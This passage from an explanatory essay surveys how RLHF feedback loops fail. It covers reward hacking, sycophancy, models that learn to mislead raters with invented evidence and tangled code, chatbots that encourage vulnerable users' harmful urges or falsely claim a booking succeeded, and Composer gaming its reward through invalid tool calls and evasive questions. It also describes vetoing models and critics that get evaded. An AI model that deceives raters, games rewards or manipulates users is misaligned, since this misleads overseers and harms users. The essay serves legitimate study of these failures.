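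Related evidence supports spreading checks across training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compared ways of auditing a policy and penalizing it for what the audit found. With the same expected penalty, frequent audits with mild penalties raised a judge model's ratings of answer quality, while rare audits with severe penalties hardly changed them.

### Combining several reward models

A trainer who has run several rounds has several reward models, and can combine them in an *ensemble* instead of relying on the latest. Suppose three reward models give a flattering answer scores of 2, 2 and −1, and all three give an honest answer 0.8. The flattering answer ranks higher if the trainer uses the average score (1 to 0.8), but the honest answer ranks higher if the trainer uses the lowest score (0.8 to −1). *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), in its review of earlier work,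 describes another approach, which is to subtract a penalty when the score is uncertain.

Wolf and colleagues found that, with their smallest reward models, averaging the scores from all the rounds did little better than using the latest model alone. Averaging the models' internal weights, which takes less compute to run, gave similar results. With reward models about twice the size, both the average and the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from pooling the labels.

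An ensemble can help only if its members make different errors. If all three models had given the flattering answer a score of 2, no way of combining their scores would have caught the mistake. Using models from different developers does not guarantee an improvement. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an ensemble of reward models from different families lowered judged quality below that of a policy trained with no audit.

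### When retraining fails to correct the error

Retraining relies on the reward model learning the right lesson from new labels. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show how this can fail in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. In one simulation, the policy had to find the best point in a ten-dimensional space, while a small reward model was retrained after every step on the 50 most recent samples. The policy first moved towards the best point, then drifted away. Retraining on the policy's own outputs had reinforced the errors in the reward model that the policy was exploiting.

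This failure was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. A larger reward model often improved the results without any change to the training method. Larger models similarly improved the results of Wolf and colleagues' ensembles.

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding a correction to the score when the policy is choosing what to learn from. In its simplest form, the correction for an answer y to prompt x is

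correction = new reward model's score for y − previous reward model's score for y

If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the new reward model probably still overrates that answer, so the correction lowers the score further. A version for comparisons was tested on a language model with 1 billion parameters. A judge model preferred this version's answers on 242 questions, preferred those from standard training on 201, and called 374 ties. A version that used the simulated rater's preferences directly won by 440 to 256, but a real trainer would not have those preferences for every candidate answer.

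The correction gives the policy credit for its effect on its own reward model, which is the third condition for an exploited loop. In these tests, the labels define true quality, so an overrated answer's score falls once the rater has judged it. If raters can be fooled, the same credit might favour answers that fool them.

New labels can also fail to reveal an error because every new pair contains it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to mention "AI" in its good answers to certain prompts but not in its poor ones. A judge model then compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. Reinforcement learning on these comparisons raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%.

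When two answers had similar content, the judge preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model was trained only on the judge's choices, so it learned to reward the word as well as the quality of the answers.

Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds, restarting the policy from the initial model each time. The word spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth. Only the fifth round largely prevented it from spreading, but quality also improved more slowly in that round. By the end of the first round, the policy used the word in almost every answer, so both answers in most new pairs contained it. Those pairs provided no evidence about whether the word mattered and could only dilute the older, misleading pairs.

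A trainer could add pairs that differ only in the word, since the judge preferred the version without it. That might not be enough, because four outside reward models that disfavoured the word still increased its use in best-of-n sampling, where the policy's better answers were the ones that contained it. The trainer would also need good answers without the word. Hahm and colleagues built this link between quality and bias on purpose, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

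### What the KL penalty prevents

Besides retraining the reward model, a trainer can use the KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the penalty and found that true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty made true quality level off earlier in training, much as stopping early would. In the best-of-n example, that would keep the policy near d = 2 and avoid the decline towards d = 4, but it would not raise the peak.

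For the same distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score but did not measurably improve true quality. A trainer watching only the score could mistake this for an improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

To set the penalty well, the trainer has to know roughly where true quality peaks. The reward model's score doesn't show this, so the trainer needs some new judgements even if they never retrain the reward model. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests allowing a larger KL divergence as the number of comparisons grows, but only as fast as the logarithm of that number.

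The penalty also measures how much the policy has changed, regardless of whether the change is good. Suppose a fifth of the starting model's answers to every prompt contain some flattery. A policy that samples only from those answers always flatters, and its KL divergence from the starting model is ln 5, or about 1.6. With the penalty coefficient of 0.05 from the earlier example, the penalty is only 0.08 points of reward. If always flattering raises the average reward by more than that, training will favor it.

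In repeated rounds, the trainer has to decide which policy to measure the distance penalty from. If each round starts from the latest policy and measures the penalty from there, the policy can move the same distance again in every round, and these small changes can add up to a large one. Measuring from the original model every time limits the total distance.

### Errors that the raters share

Collecting more labels corrects for raters' random mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that raters choose at random 10% of the time. If raters pick the better answer the rest of the time, they choose it in 95% of all comparisons, and the reward model soon learns to rank the answers correctly.

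If 60% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a cautious true one, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the false answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 0.40, so the data barely establish which answer raters prefer. Collecting 10,000 comparisons reduces the margin to about 0.04. The reward model then ranks the false answer first with almost no statistical uncertainty, and another round with the same raters will reinforce that ranking.

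Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments omit this gap between what raters choose and what they want. Wolf and colleagues' experiments also omit it because the simulated rater's judgement counts as true quality. Their findings therefore show how well new labels repair the reward model when those labels are right.

OpenAI noted in 2017 that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind of video would have kept rewarding the robot for only appearing to grasp the object.

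## Protecting the judgement of the people who rate

In one OpenAI experiment, human evaluators approved of a robot hand that seemed to grasp an object but was only hovering in front of the camera. The researchers then added white lines to show depth, and the evaluators stopped approving, because they wanted a real grasp and could now see that there wasn't one.

Depth cues would not have helped if the evaluators had liked the look of the hovering hand, or if watching hundreds of clumsy robots had lowered their idea of a good grasp. A trainer who wants to protect raters' judgement therefore has to know which problem they face:

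1. *Hidden errors*: the rater wants the right answer but cannot see that this one is wrong.
2. *Welcome errors*: the rater prefers the wrong answer, for example because it is flattering.
3. *Shifting standards*: the rater's idea of a good answer changes with what they have seen.

### Errors that raters cannot see

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured hidden errors on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test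 cases. Raters on both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

The models did not train on these raters' verdicts. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

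| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

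Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 for the original model's) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. On one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the dataset's tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The original model's program was clear enough for raters to see that it left out a condition. The trained model's program passed all three tests that raters wrote for it, and they accepted it.

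On the reading task, the original model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. The trained model defended one answer throughout, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. The share of correct outputs rose, while raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters also accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after the original training. This suggests that mainly the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, taught the models to mislead.

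The time limit matters in judging these results. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so raters with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, but they note that developers often use feedback from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each judgement.

Another round of labelling by these raters would not correct the reward model, because they would mark about two-thirds of the wrong answers to the reading questions as right.

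### Errors that raters like

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. To look for a cause, they analysed existing preference data and found that an answer was more likely to win a comparison if it matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

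A slight preference of this kind can turn into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the policy that scores best under a KL penalty. In the notation used earlier, where β is the price of distance from the starting model π₀, that policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and the starting model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. For simplicity, all agreeing answers get one reward, all correcting answers get another, and β = 0.05. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the raters' preference into a reward gap, and the formula above converts that gap into how often the trained model agrees with the user.

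| Comparisons that agreement wins | Reward gap | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 36% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 93% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 99.9% |

Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, so these figures are upper limits on the effect. They also depend on the starting model, because training can't amplify agreement with the mistake if that model's outputs never agree with it.

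In practice some agreeing answers score better than others. Shapira and colleagues show that light training increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this happens exactly when the following quantity is positive, averaged over pairs with one answer of each kind:

bias = average of ln[ P(agreement preferred) / P(correction preferred) ]

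Raters can favour agreement in most pairs and still have a negative bias. Suppose ten equally likely agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. Nine of them win 55% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, wins 5%. In log-odds, the bias is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10, or about −0.11, so very light training makes agreement slightly rarer. Stronger training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, which are the nine plausible agreeing ones. At β = 0.05, agreement rises from 20% to about 93%. A trainer who checks the policy early could therefore see sycophancy fall shortly before it rises.

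Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion, or an objection to the model's answer, to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Optimization can therefore reduce sycophancy when the reward model favours correction, but across all the prompts, a model trained with reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic than it was before that training.

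Raters' preferences may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 checkpoints saved before or after post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant). It separates how much a user's claim shifts a model's answer from how firm that answer was initially, and concludes that post-training changes the initial firmness far more. A model that changes its answers because they were not firm to begin with might continue to do so even if raters stopped rewarding agreement. Post-training usually includes imitation as well as RLHF, so this result does not isolate the effect of either.

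People also prefer flattering models when the advice concerns their own lives. In the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants talked to either a sycophantic model or a less sycophantic one about a conflict with another person. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

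These participants were not rating answers for training, but a developer who trained on their scores would reward the advice that left them less willing to reconcile. Users' approval also contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that raters are more likely to reward their own misconceptions when they judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Having different people write the prompts and rate the answers might help, though a separate rater may share the misconception or prefer the kinder answer.

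They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level. In the example where agreement wins 55% of comparisons, this penalty is 0.20, the same as the reward gap. They did not test the penalty in training. It requires a program that detects agreement, and a policy could learn to endorse a belief through selective framing that the program misses.

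### Standards that change with exposure

There is almost no direct evidence on whether paid raters' standards shift as they see more of a learner's outputs. To find out, a trainer has to show a rater the same outputs again later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that widely used preference datasets don't include such repeats.

The best evidence on changing standards comes from the public. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters did not know which models they were judging. For the same pair, the share of votes saying "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3%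 in 2024.

The same voters became harsher about the same pairs, so a change in who voted does not fully explain the shift. However, Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. Having just seen a strong model did not affect how harshly people voted, which suggests that they adjusted slowly to better AI in general.

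People's choices between two answers were steadier than their judgements of whether answers were acceptable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Collecting comparisons therefore protects a trainer from this kind of change better than asking whether each answer is acceptable.

A learner would exploit the feedback loop if its outputs shifted raters' standards in its favour, for instance by getting raters so used to compliments that plain answers seemed cold. Harsher standards are not an example of this, because they lower the learner's score. The Arena records contain no text, so they cannot show whether voters came to prefer any particular style.

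People's choices also vary from day to day without any lasting change in standards. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If each choice follows a person's usual preference with a fixed probability, that probability is about 80%. The sample is small, but it suggests that choices are more random than Christiano and colleagues allowed for in their reward model.

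Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that raters may not notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. On some trials, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to object in 91% of 200 such trials, and many defended the answer they had rejected. Asking raters to justify their choices is therefore a poor check on whether those choices are stable.

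Unstable labels can also go unnoticed in the reward model. When Wu randomly swapped 10% of the labels in a preference dataset, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 30% did far more damage when the affected pairs were close calls, where people's choices are least stable, than when they had a clear winner.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful work could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Suppose rested raters choose a reassuring answer over a more careful one 40% of the time, and strained raters do so 60% of the time. If strained raters supply 70% of the labels, raters choose the reassuring answer in 54% of comparisons overall. More labels from the same workforce would not correct this, or other errors that raters share.

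Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no data of their own. They report that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content and less from people who rank answers, though workers may move between the two jobs.

A trainer can discard the most inconsistent raters, but this may change the results substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering also keeps raters who are consistently wrong. A trainer can separate lasting drift from random variation by mixing in anchor items, which are fixed outputs that raters see again at intervals.

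### More time and better tools

The obvious way to catch more hidden errors is to give raters more time. Making 10,000 judgements takes 500 hours at three minutes each, but 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each, which is long enough to read one of Wen and colleagues' passages.

The benefit of giving raters more time is harder to estimate. One of the reading reward models was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. Training on that reward model still raised the share of wrong answers that raters accepted by 24 percentage points. This is weak evidence against giving raters more time, because the reward model was an imperfect copy of those judgements and the raters who were later misled had only three minutes.

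Giving raters more time is unlikely to stop them from approving errors they like, since a rater who prefers answers that agree with them may still prefer those answers after careful reading. It could also increase the strain on raters if the trainer lengthens shifts instead of hiring more people.

A tool can help raters see what they would otherwise miss, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Persuasive writing has no effect on a test that runs a program and checks its output, but a learner can still find programs that pass the test without solving the problem. Training on two simple tests taught Wen and colleagues' model to write such programs, which then also passed tests that raters had written themselves. Training on the dataset's full set of tests, about 34 per problem, worked much better. People had written those tests without a time limit, so such tests save raters time only after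 someone has done the work of writing them.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, such a detector gave a flawed program a higher suspicion score than a sound one 99.3% of the time. On models that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead, even an improved version did little better than chance. Trainers should therefore test such tools on errors that arise in normal training before relying on them.

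### Critiques and debate

A second model can help the rater by writing a critique that points out possible mistakes. Wen and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who tested model-written critiques on subtle, misleading errors, and McAleese and colleagues (2024), who found that model critics help catch bugs in model-written code. Most studies of such aids have not included misleading errors, so little is known about how well the aids work against a policy that has learned to fool raters.

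Training can also make a critic less useful. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers contain errors that the critic always exposes, half contain errors it always misses, and unaided raters accept 65% of each kind. With the critic's help, they accept 32.5% of wrong answers. But training on their verdicts rewards wrong answers only when the critic misses the errors. Once all the model's wrong answers contain errors that the critic misses, the raters accept 65% of them again. The trainer would have to keep testing the critic on the latest policy's mistakes and retraining it, much as they retrain a reward model.

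If a critic objects to sound answers, raters either waste time checking the objections or start rejecting good work. A critic that learned from the same raters might also miss the same errors they do.

Critiques can reduce welcome errors if they point out a mistake the rater would care about, but they cannot help when the rater knows about the mistake and still prefers the answer.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the rater doesn't have to find every error alone. Wen and colleagues cite mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate improved people's judgement.

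Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Training on the verdicts favours sound arguments if the correct side wins 70% of debates, but it strengthens clever rhetoric if that rhetoric wins the false side 55% of them. Debate also takes more work per label than a simple rating, because the models write several arguments and the rater reads them all.

Replacing the human judge with a model would save time, but models are easy to sway too. Wu asked 15 language models to pick the better of two answers, then explicitly pressured them to change their choices. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. A judge that never talks to the learner would not face such a conversation, but an answer could contain similar pressure.

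Critics and debaters do not keep a rater's standards fixed. Reading their arguments all day might change what a rater expects from an answer, and researchers do not appear to have measured whether it does.

### Feedback after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried asking for feedback after the rater had learned how the advice turned out. A person who rates advice immediately has to guess what will come of it, and the adviser can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues distinguish two scores:

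Foresight score = expected benefit, given what the person believes after the conversation

Hindsight score = expected benefit, given what a separate model of the world predicts

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot admits this, the shopper buys nothing and may give it a middling rating. If it falsely says that one model qualifies, the shopper leaves happy and finds out at home. Immediate feedback therefore favours the lie, even though the shopper would rate the honest answer higher after finding out. A chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings made this false claim about 8K televisions.

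Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad advice in order to collect ratings raises ethical problems. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the outcomes:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model predicts the result, such as whether the product meets the customer's needs.
3. A simulated judge sees that result and compares the chatbot's service with another example.
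4. Training makes the preferred kind of service more common.

They trained one chatbot in this way and another on immediate feedback, then tested both with 200 people on shopping tasks. They scored benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
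|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the more useful chatbot. The people in this study tested the finished models, and a language model supplied all the training feedback. The experiment therefore shows that people benefited from models trained with this method, but it doesn't show how well the method works when people provide the hindsight ratings.

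The method also limits how much the learner can influence the feedback it receives. The model that predicts outcomes does not see the conversation, so a chatbot cannot improve the predicted outcome of buying a bad television by praising it. It could still steer customers towards products that the predictor overrates. The judge sees both the conversation and the outcome, so the chatbot's charm could still affect the judgement somewhat.

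Hindsight works best on hidden errors that later come to light, and helps less when no consequence follows. In Liang and colleagues' test with people, customers who bought nothing received no new information, so they could not use their second ratings to penalize a chatbot that had talked them out of a suitable product. Raters can also check advice against a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, that does not depend on their current standards, but many kinds of advice have no such requirement.

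Hindsight feedback seems to have a smaller effect on errors that users welcome. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the model trained on hindsight feedback 0.667. This may be because such errors are harder to discover afterwards. Shoppers soon find out that a television lacks 8K resolution, but someone whose chatbot took their side in a quarrel may never learn how the other person would have responded to an apology.

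## Training on users' reactions and on the model's own output

Developers of popular chatbots can collect feedback without paying raters. Users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, complain about bad answers, and come back the next day or stay away. A developer can turn any of these reactions into a reward. Users know what they wanted from an answer, which a paid rater has to guess. But users follow no guidelines, they often rate advice about their own lives, and the chatbot may have a lot of information about them.

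A developer can also reuse a model's best-scoring answers as examples for the next model to imitate. A habit encouraged by a reward can then persist after the developer removes that reward.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated the first of these loops. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and repeated three steps:

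1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, and a language model playing each user rates the replies from 1 to 10.
2. The trainer treats the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
3. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad, makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely.

They ran this in four settings. At first every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could win a high rating from them.

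| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A risky choice that the simulated user then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
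| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. Another developer's larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. In the booking and advice settings, the trainer averaged the ratings over two turns, so the score for the chatbot's first reply also depended on how the user felt later.

Real users differ, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users gameable. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, as it might in a product with a memory feature. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else suitable advice.

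An example with made-up numbers shows how targeting gameable users can raise ratings. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a harmful reply raises their ratings by 4 points but lowers everyone else's by 4. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, giving that reply to everyone lowers the average rating by 3.84 points. Now suppose complete trust in the chatbot is recorded in the profiles of 90% of gameable users and 1% of other users. A user with such a profile has a 65% chance of being gameable, so giving these users the harmful reply raises their average rating by 1.2 points.

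The clue that distinguishes gameable users from others can be arbitrary. In one variation, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles described users as gullible. In another, both groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

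Williams and colleagues point out that users' feedback is easier to exploit than paid raters' feedback. A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing in standard safety-training data (up to 75% of the total), did little to reduce the harm. But it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

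The other remedy was a second model that vetoed harmful conversations before training. The four versions tested included one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used vetoed conversations as negative examples. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking. The vetoing model often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors. In the therapy and politics settings, the vetoing model caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce openly harmful replies by training on the borderline conversations that got through.

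These experiments show what training can produce when conditions favour harmful behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices led to good experiences more often than they would in real life. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns. This did not significantly increase the harm, but they attribute that result to unstable training.

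### A heart as the reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Meta with real users. People using the Meta AI chatbot could hold a finger on a message to add a heart, and they did so for about one message in 1,000.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart, using a million messages with extra hearted ones added to make up 10% of the data. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests.

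They then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted at 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
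| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 19%.

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The model version trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes several turns in a row, when the user had typed only "ok" or gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

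The farewells probably explain little of the increase in hearts, although they are the easiest change to spot. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, the 2.1-percentage-point increase in such messages would account for only about 7% of the extra hearts. Han and colleagues found that the chatbot had mainly become more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

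The reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering unsafe examples out of the reward model's training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell in both versions. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness.

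Sparse reactions may make it harder for a chatbot to learn to target a minority of users. If 2% of users are gameable and react as rarely as everyone else, a million messages contain only about 20 hearts from them, whereas every conversation in Williams and colleagues' simulation had a rating. But a product with hundreds of millions of users collects far more than a million messages, and people who depend on a chatbot might react more often than others.

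If a developer repeats this process, messages from the new chatbot will train the next reward model. If users ignore pointless farewells, that model will score farewells lower, as it would after new comparisons in ordinary RLHF. A cheerful tone that users keep rewarding would probably grow stronger with each round, whether or not the answers are good.

### Retraining every few hours

Users' reactions can be a better guide when users have to use the result themselves. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained a model called Tab on whether programmers accepted its suggested edits. Each cycle of releasing a model and collecting new data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes mean that users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total and had far fewer to dismiss.

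Cursor now trains a larger model, Composer, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from people's use of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before releasing it. By Cursor's own figures, in a comparison on live users, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

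Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It has to issue a tool call in the correct format to edit a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call.

Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and Composer succeeds at a type of task 30% of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.4 points on average. A broken call earns nothing because the trainer throws the example away. Making a broken call is therefore better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, so each one loses a point.

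Composer's other trick, which was harder to recognise, was to avoid risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were useful, so Cursor couldn't treat them all as failures. The team noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward to stop the decline.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because users who are trying to finish their work will object. This holds for a model that stops editing, but the argument is weaker for a bug that nobody notices for a month, because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment often missed bugs even when their job was to look for them.

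Users' follow-up messages contain more information than a button press, since they often explain what was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the user's next message as a hint about how the model should have answered. Training this way on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, improved the model's scores for instruction following and alignment without degrading its other abilities. Because the conversations had already been collected, the experiment did not test what happens when changes in a model's behavior affect the messages it later learns from.

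### The GPT-4o update

Users' reactions contributed to a failure in ChatGPT in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

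In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, it reported that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time.

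OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. Changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while each of two new rewards scores it 2 points above. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and one new reward has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 − 0.4). If both new rewards are added at 0.2 each, the main reward's weight falls to 0.6, and the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher (0.8 − 0.6).

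OpenAI's checks before releasing the update mostly gave good results. It ran its usual automated tests, including tests of behaviour, but none of its release tests covered sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measured thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because the update had been trained partly to get thumbs-ups, a good trial result was weak evidence that its answers had improved.

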